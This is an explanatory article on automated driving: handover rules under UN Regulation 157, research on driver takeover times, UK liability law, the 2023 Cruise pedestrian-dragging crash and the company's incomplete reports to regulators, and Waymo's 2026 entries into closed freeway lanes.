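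The regulation took effect on January 22, 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. It limited these systems to 60 km/h (37 mph), roughly the speed of a motorway traffic jam. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) in January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The minimum time a driver gets to respond is still ten seconds.

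### A handover, step by step

The driver may be watching a film on the car's central screen when the car detects a situation it cannot handle and the handover begins. If the situation can be predicted, as with a motorway exit, the car must send the takeover request early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. For less predictable situations, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must send the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so if one of its components fails, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

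The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the film stops. Within four seconds, the request must become more urgent and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving meanwhile. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop unless something is in the way.

The driver can take over by grasping the wheel, but the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating. Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel triggers a takeover request but does not switch the system off.

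Once the driver has taken over, the car is not allowed to switch to cruise control or automatic lane-keeping by itself. This prevents the kind of partial shutdown that confused some Autopilot drivers.

If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request, or immediately if a severe fault occurs. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. According to Mercedes, Drive Pilot follows the same sequence, then places an emergency call and unlocks the car's doors.

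The distances involved grow quickly with speed:

| Speed | Distance in 4 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 10 seconds plus braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 106 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car therefore has to send its request more than half a kilometre before a known exit. For a fallen load, the distance depends on how far away the sensors can detect it, and the load may be much less than ten seconds away. The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but the road ahead may not be clear for that long.

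The car therefore has to handle emergencies itself, even after it has requested that the driver take over. The regulation requires it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. Ford's BlueCruise, by contrast, relied on the driver to do this at highway speeds. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must have some strategy for reducing the danger.

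The car also has to check that someone is available to take over. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it sends a takeover request. A driver who passed out just after a check could travel for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop, though the car is supposed to be driving competently throughout.

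All of this depends on the car detecting its own limits, which Tesla's Full Self-Driving apparently failed to do in glare and fog. Stopping can also be dangerous, and an automated car can do harm while trying to reach a safer place, as a Cruise car did in San Francisco in 2023. A Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among many rules that might be modified in June 2026, so some details above may have changed.

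### How long people take

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of takeover time. The average across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is of little use for predicting takeover time in any particular situation.

Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing a driver's return to control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two common definitions. Some experimenters stop timing when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Studies cited in the review found that the time drivers take to get physically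 ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The review uses the second definition because it is more likely to reflect a conscious decision.

Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene, because someone can swerve on purpose into a lane they haven't checked. According to the review, drivers who have very little time to take over tend to do so quickly but poorly, and some overreact.

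Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment covered by the review, drivers were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over. Younger drivers took an average of 3.61 seconds and older drivers 4.33, with standard deviations of about 1.8 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this experiment followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for such data, about one driver in 100 in each group would need more than ten seconds.

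Under Regulation 157, those drivers' cars should begin to stop. A driver who responds too quickly may be in more danger, because the car gives up control once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road. The car can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether they have noticed a motorcycle beside them.

### Two simulator experiments

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) studied the speed and quality of takeovers separately. Fifty-seven drivers used a simulator at Delft University of Technology, on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. While the car drove, each person did a memory task that involved watching a moving blue box. The car beeped three times and displayed a message seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead, which is about 194 metres at 100 km/h. The driver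 then had to take over and change lanes.

Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task. After exclusions, 466 takeovers remained. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict performance from drivers' characteristics, then tested whether adding information about situation awareness and spare capacity improved its predictions. Spare capacity is the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. The researchers measured both situation awareness and spare capacity with questionnaires and eye tracking.

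Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover, both in drivers' own ratings and in the path the car followed. This suggests that a fast response is weak evidence of a good takeover. However, much of the data on awareness and capacity came from drivers' reports after each takeover, and their sense of how it had gone may have influenced their answers.

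In their simulator study, Azimi and colleagues measured a later part of the takeover, from the driver's first meaningful input until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. The 38 drivers, whose average age was 28, each faced six takeovers. With no secondary task, this part took an estimated 15.1 seconds when the hazard was a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds when it was a crashed or stopped vehicle. A conversation or a memory task changed these times by less than a second.

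A takeover can therefore last much longer than the commonly quoted averages of two or three seconds, and a time budget that covers only the driver's first input leaves out most of it. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a driver who slows down for a pedestrian will take more time to get past.

### Limits of simulator evidence

Experimenters use simulators because they cannot ethically surprise people with a real crash. But nobody in a simulator is in danger, and participants know that something is going to happen. In the Delft experiment, each request came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, much too soon for drivers to get as bored as they would on a long motorway trip. By the ninth request, the drivers had also had more practice than most owners would get in months. These differences probably make drivers look more capable than they would be on the road, although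 the lack of danger could make some of them slower.

Takeover times from real cars are hard to compare with those from simulators. The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the 2019 meta-analysis. The review treats this as a difference between real cars and simulators. But the people in the real cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, and that may explain more of the gap. There is little public evidence on how owners respond when they are reading a book in a Level 3 car.

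General Motors is using a simulator to develop its own system. St. John and Householder (2026) report in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* that hundreds of volunteers have sat in real GM vehicles surrounded by a simulated road while the company measured their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress.

### Design choices

A longer warning helps slow drivers, up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse if the warning is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Instead of a fixed warning time, Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. They do not specify the best length, and a car that underestimated the time a driver needed would give a short warning to someone who needed a longer one. The car also cannot warn about something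 beyond the range of its sensors unless a map or another vehicle has reported it.

As a compromise, staged alerts begin with a gentle signal that lets the driver finish a sentence, then give a stronger one in case the driver missed the first. Drivers may learn to wait for the stronger signal, as the people who borrowed Teslas did with Autopilot's reminders. Waiting matters less at Level 3, where the car is supposed to monitor the road in the meantime.

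The form of the alert has a measurable but small effect. The review gives these average takeover times from an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in 2019, in which an urgent request interrupted people who were talking on the phone or watching a video:

| Alert | On the phone (seconds) | Watching a video (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration only | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound only | 2.32 | 2.23 |
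| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Using two kinds of signal instead of a visual one alone saved about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, and adding a third saved almost no more time. The standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, so differences between people were larger than differences between alerts. Using several signals is still worthwhile because someone wearing headphones or looking out of a side window might miss one entirely.

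Carmakers can also restrict what the driver does while the car is driving. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens during a takeover request, but the car has no control over a phone or a paperback. The 2019 meta-analysis found slower takeovers when people were using a hand-held device or looking at something other than the road. An outright ban on other activities would remove the main reason to buy a Level 3 car, and might not keep drivers alert. Participants in the study by Azimi and colleagues rated monitoring the car with nothing else to do as more mentally demanding than doing the memory task. That task was spoken and left their eyes free, so the result does not support letting drivers read.

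Another option is to return control gradually. Regulation 157 allows the car to keep correcting the steering after the driver takes over and to fade this help out. This might prevent the overcorrections that Bainbridge expected from out-of-practice operators. However, the driver may not know how much of the steering they control while the help fades, so the car would need a very clear display.

The most radical option is to eliminate the handover, as at Level 4. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems. They require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules cover systems with and without a person as the fallback.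 If a person is the fallback, the car must verify that they are ready before it transfers control.

Removing the handover avoids most of the problems in these experiments, but it makes the engineering much harder. Most drivers respond to a handover request, so a Level 3 car that stops in its lane when they don't will rarely have to stop. A car without a fallback driver would regularly block roads if it stopped in its lane every time it reached its limits.

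### Responsibility under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Regulation 157 sets requirements for the car and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers those duties. It applies only to cars that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, which excludes Level 2 systems.

The Act makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answerable to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, they cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition.

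The Act calls a takeover request a transition demand. The demand starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. Their immunity lasts until they take control or the period ends, whichever comes first. If they do nothing, they can be prosecuted as the driver once the period ends. The car must still deal safely with their failure to respond.

Suppose the person has ten seconds to take over after the car issues a demand. If the car runs a red light at six seconds, while it is still driving itself, the company is responsible. If it commits an offence at 12 seconds because nobody has taken over, the person may be liable. If the car never issued a demand because it failed to detect thick fog, the person would normally keep their immunity. This seems much fairer than expecting someone to notice the fog when the law allows them to look away.

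The Act also gives people a reason to use the whole transition period, since they become responsible as soon as they take control. This is probably good for safety, given the evidence on hurried takeovers. The sharp cutoff is harder to defend for the small share of people who are trying to respond but need longer. They could become legally responsible for a car before they understand how to control it safely, which resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. How often this happens will depend mainly on the length of the period regulators require.

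The Act governs criminal responsibility and the regulation of companies. A 2018 law already covers compensation in Britain. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

In June 2025 the government said it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the rules on transition demands do not yet apply.

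### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

By late 2026, Level 3 had almost disappeared from new private cars in Europe and the United States. Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached the US in late 2023 and was the country's only eyes-off system for private cars, according to *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran). In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced a software update that let it work in some construction zones, but the company left it out of the updated S-Class in 2026.

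Low demand, rather than safety, seems to have been the reason. Drive Pilot could eventually drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany, but heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that too few customers wanted a system that had so many restrictions and could require them to take over within seconds. S&P Global (2026) describes Level 3 systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. It also reports that BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series because demand is too low to make it profitable, and that Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. Audi had given up on Level 3 years earlier, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026).

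Customers want to stop watching the road at normal motorway speeds, where the car travels furthest during a ten-second handover and stopping in the lane is most dangerous. Since 2023, the UN has allowed systems that work at 130 km/h, so its speed limit was no longer the main obstacle in Germany. Engineers still had to build a car whose sensors could detect things far enough ahead, and manufacturers had to accept more responsibility for its driving. TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) cites high costs and liability as reasons carmakers have abandoned Level 3.

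China has approved two Level 3 models, both in December 2025. Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain expressways in Chongqing, and Arcfox's Alpha S at up to 80 km/h on certain highways around Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane. In October 2026 Deepal's chairman said these were still the only two, according to IT之家's *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (2026). He accused other companies of exaggerating when they advertised "Level 3 standard" cars. *China Approves 2 EVs Not Tesla for Level-3 Self-Driving* reports that the approvals are for trials run by the makers' ride-hailing units. TechInsights does not consider the trials commercial launches.

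Several companies plan to try again at higher speeds. Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei, China, and hopes to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). GM plans to launch eyes-off driving on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and an analyst told St. John and Householder that a group of companies is aiming for that year. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

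In the meantime, Mercedes is selling more Level 2 automation. From spring 2027, its US customers will be able to take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. That is 26 mph faster than Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

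## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a driverless car that moved after a collision

A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so everyone in and around it depends on what the software does when something goes wrong. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

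The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Many passages in the public version of the annex are blacked out, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed nobody from the agencies that accused Cruise of misleading them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that General Motors was also a client and that the report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. The timings of the crash come largely from the car's data and are probably more reliable than employees' recollections of what they told regulators.

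### From the green light to the final stop

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane with nobody inside. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

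| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph. |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car is doing about 13.5 mph. |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right. |
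| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 after | It stops. |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 after | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, with a rear tyre on her legs. |

Police thought the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault, and Quinn Emanuel is right that the Cruise car would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. But the Nissan played no part in the Cruise car moving again after the collision.

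### What the car lost track of

The Cruise car sped up while the woman was crossing its lane because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. This left less time to respond if anything unexpected happened. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that speeding up may have broken California law, which requires drivers to take care and slow down as necessary for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

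The software then failed to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman. It was tracking both, and by 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether the Nissan might hit her and send her into the Cruise car's lane.

Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It estimated that a person needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to stop, so a human driver would probably have hit her too.

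After the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, it still treated the unidentified object ahead as a possible person and braked hard, but most of the braking came after the car had hit her.

### Why it pulled over

After detecting a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the response depended on factors including who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact with a possible pedestrian triggered an emergency stop. The software classified a side impact as less serious and directed the car to stop in the outermost lane.

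The software worked out where the impact had occurred from where its sensors had last placed the object. The woman was low on the ground and very close to the car, whose body hid all but one raised leg from the lidars. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Misplacing her mattered more than failing to identify her, because the software was already treating her as a possible pedestrian and would have responded the same way if it had identified her correctly.

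The car's digital map also had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car had already stopped in that lane, where the pull-over rule required it to be, but because of the map error the software calculated that it still had to move. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misjudging the impact.

While the car was moving, its sensors picked up several signs that something was wrong. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. One wheel spun against her body. The software finally stopped the car because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which it classified as a mechanical fault. This limited her injuries, because the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

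### A good rule for most collisions

Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, because a driverless taxi stopped in a live lane could cause a second crash. Cruise's cars had also blocked roads before, and San Francisco's emergency crews had complained dozens of times about driverless cars getting in their way. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suspects that this criticism led Cruise to make its cars move so soon after a collision, though the published pages of the annex do not give the reason.

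The rule relied on the sensors just after an impact, when they were least able to show where a person was. A car that moves when it should wait may crush someone, which is far worse than holding up traffic for a few seconds and running some risk of being hit from behind. The rule looks doubtful even for a genuine side impact with a pedestrian, who could fall in front of a rear wheel.

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, but it was much less likely to do harm before it started moving. Stopping in a live lane is often a poor outcome, but here it was the right one. Koopman recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves.

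The woman had been on the hood, and the car had bumped over her. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. People do not always act on that knowledge, as the Nissan's driver showed. But a driver who remembers just seeing a person in front of the car can infer that she may now be under it, even without good tracking data or a view of her.

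Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. That seems likely, even though the safety driver in Tempe braked only after the impact. In San Francisco, a driver would have felt the collision almost nine seconds before the car's final stop.

### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who responded to requests from the cars and did not continuously supervise the driving. The car sent a request for help after the collision but started to pull over without waiting for a response.

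Staff had no realistic chance to intervene. They connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. According to notes from Cruise's later interviews, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. Cruise told regulators that the car had moved on its own and that staff gave no input until it had stopped for good.

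If the car had waited for permission to move, an operator who had seen the woman on the hood would probably have refused. Koopman argues that a brief wait is justified after any detected collision, despite public pressure to clear the road. Here the wait would have been short, since the connection to remote staff took only seconds. But remote staff are a weaker safeguard than this suggests. Apparently based on their reports, Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor, and it took two hours to classify it as more serious.

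There is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's voice link to tell the remote staff to keep the car still, and firefighters lifted it off the pedestrian.

### What Cruise showed the authorities

Regulators also lost some of their control over driverless cars after the crash. They could restrict Cruise only if they knew what its cars had done, and they depended heavily on Cruise for that information. An engineer posted about the car's second movement in an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions.

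| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Did Cruise discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video on October 3, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Video that kept freezing on October 3; full file that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed on October 3; full file on October 13 | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video on October 3, played several times | Yes, when officials asked |
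| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call on October 3; full file on October 19 | No |
| Journalists | A clip that left out the dragging | No |

The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full version, and a search of the presenter's computer could not establish which version was shown. Hours after senior staff knew that the car had moved again, Cruise was still telling journalists that it had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

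Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The best evidence for the second finding is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city officials' questions, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

Other evidence suggests that some employees were at least content for regulators not to notice that the car had moved after the collision. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a senior lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the video froze, nobody described what it would have shown. According to second-hand accounts, one participant said after the DMV briefing that they had "dodged a bullet".

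The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to blame on a technical problem. NHTSA's Standing General Order calls for a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, which a paralegal drafted and senior staff reviewed, and out of the ten-day report that followed. Cruise included the dragging in its third report only after General Motors urged it to.

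These omissions affected safety as well as trust. On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event. Cars with the same collision software kept operating for more than three weeks. If regulators had understood on the first day that the car had driven off with someone underneath, they could have questioned that decision.

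On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It gave two reasons: the cars could not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose probably mattered more. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

### Penalties and General Motors' exit

Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

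The official penalties were much smaller. Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000, and in June 2024 the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

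In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It turned to automation for private cars, including its planned eyes-off system. GM did not list the crash among its reasons, but because of it Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service while its competitors kept operating.

### The software change and later rules

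Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said that a car with the update would have stayed still on October 2. But its engineers already knew what happened in the collision they were testing against, as Uber's did when they simulated the Tempe crash. Cruise did not explain in the recall filing how the new software decides when to stay still, so it is hard to judge how well it would handle a different collision. The recall also covered only the response after a collision, not the software's failure to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the woman.

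At the time, California's definition of a minimal risk condition covered cases where the automated system failed or a person did not take over when asked, but it did not mention collisions. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires driverless cars to have a voice link between emergency crews and remote staff. Cruise's car already had such a link, but it helped rescuers only after the dragging.

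The UN rules adopted in June 2026 are broader and use a competent human driver as the standard. By Exponent's own account, the Cruise car fell short of that standard when it moved after the collision. But under a general standard, each developer still has to work out which collisions its cars should not drive away from, and Cruise employees had described a crash like this one as an "insane hypothetical".

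## Waymo and closed freeways, 2026: construction zones and police traffic breaks

Roadworks are a routine part of driving, unlike the Cruise crash that employees called an "insane hypothetical". In November 2025 Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Alphabet, became the first to offer robotaxi rides on freeways, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Over the next year, its driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Nobody was hurt. The passengers could not drive the cars, so the software, the company's staff and sometimes the police had to stop them.

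### Past the signs and between the cones

Waymo described the first incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

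A month later, on May 18, seven Waymo cars already on the freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into the next lane, which was closed for ongoing construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or "inappropriately" prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo did not say what those hazards were or how many of the seven cars had each problem.

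These failures were rare. Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between April 11 and May 18, while the filing listed 13 cars. But most of those zones were presumably on city streets, where cars drive more slowly, so these figures are weak evidence of the failure rate on freeways. Waymo also mentioned "other events" without counting them.

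The failures also came in clusters, with five cars on one day and seven on another. When one person misreads a closure, the next driver may not repeat the mistake, but cars running the same software are likely to keep misreading it in the same way until the company notices and keeps the rest away. Keeping those cars away quickly matters as much as getting help to the first car quickly.

### How software can choose a closed lane

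A car can detect a line of cones and still drive through it. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, often compares several possible paths. It gives each one a penalty for every risk and drawback, adds up the penalties, and takes the path with the lowest total.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Waymo's planner may work quite differently. A car is travelling at 60 mph when a truck ahead starts to drift into its lane. The lane on the other side is closed, but there is a gap between the cones. The car has two options:

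- It can stay in its lane and brake hard. This carries a 2 percent chance that someone hits it from behind. If such a collision costs 1,000 points, the risk costs 20 points (0.02 × 1,000). The harsh braking adds 5, for a total of 25.
- It can move over. The chance of hitting a vehicle that the sensors can see is only 0.1 percent, which costs 1 point. The planner then adds a penalty for entering a closed lane, multiplied by the probability that the lane really is closed.

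The choice depends on that probability and that penalty:

| Situation | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Cost of moving over | Cost of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure recognized, penalty too low | 90% | 20 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 25 | Move over |
| Closure missed, penalty adequate | 2% | 500 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 25 | Move over |
| Closure recognized, penalty adequate | 90% | 500 | 1 + 450 = 451 | 25 | Stay and brake |

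Either mistake is enough to send the car into the closed lane. In the first row, the planner's choice is reasonable given its numbers, because it avoids a detected danger by accepting one scored as minor. But the penalty of 20 doesn't account for workers who may be standing behind a parked truck further along.

Engineers could raise the penalty to, say, 5,000 points. The car would then stay in its lane even in the second row, because moving over would incur 101 points. But it would also avoid lanes that are open. If a crew had left a few cones on the shoulder and the software estimated a 1 percent chance that the lane beside them was closed, moving into it would incur 51 points. The car would brake hard instead and risk being hit from behind. Ford faced much the same trade-off when it decided how readily its cars should brake for stopped vehicles.

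An absolute ban on crossing a line of cones would also cause problems, because crews sometimes use cones to guide traffic across painted lane markings, and an officer may wave cars through a gap.

### Why work zones are hard to read

Driverless cars rely on detailed digital maps, which usually match the freeway very well. A road crew can change that in an hour by closing a lane or shifting all the traffic onto the shoulder, and it may close a different lane the next night. According to Fox News, the car then has to work out what counts as a lane, a barrier or a sign. If the map shows an open lane and the cameras show cones, the software has to choose between them. Relying on the cameras is usually right, but the map can also help the car recognize that a stray cone doesn't close a lane.

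Cones and signs are easy enough to detect but harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how they are arranged and what is happening around them. One cone on the shoulder may mean nothing, while twenty in a diagonal line mean that the lane is ending. Cones along a closed freeway lane can stand several car lengths apart, leaving gaps large enough to drive through. A person understands that the row closes the lane, but software that looks for physically clear space may treat each gap as an opening. Some gaps really are entrances for the crew's trucks. A "ramp closed" sign may apply only at night, or may be left over from last week.

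People in work zones also give instructions by hand. A worker may raise a palm to stop a driver or to ask a colleague to wait. Drivers work out which from where the worker is looking and what the other cars are doing.

It is best to deal with a closure before a Level 4 car enters it, because once the car is behind the cones, it has no easy way to reach a safe state. Stopping obstructs the crew, driving on endangers the workers, and returning to the open lanes means merging from a slow lane into fast traffic.

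### The June fix

Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The July 2 version gave more detail.

According to that later version, the new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. These changes correspond to the two causes Waymo had named. The car would also slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This seems the most useful of the three changes because it works even when the software is uncertain. If the software estimates a 30 percent chance that the car is in a work zone, the car can still slow down, which gives the software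 more time to determine whether it is in one and reduces the harm if the car hits something.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

### New incidents in the autumn

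After the fix, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

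It is unclear whether the fix reduced such incidents. They fell only slightly, from 13 in 38 days to 11 in 40, but Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the autumn, or passing more roadworks. It has not published the mileage needed to compare the two periods.

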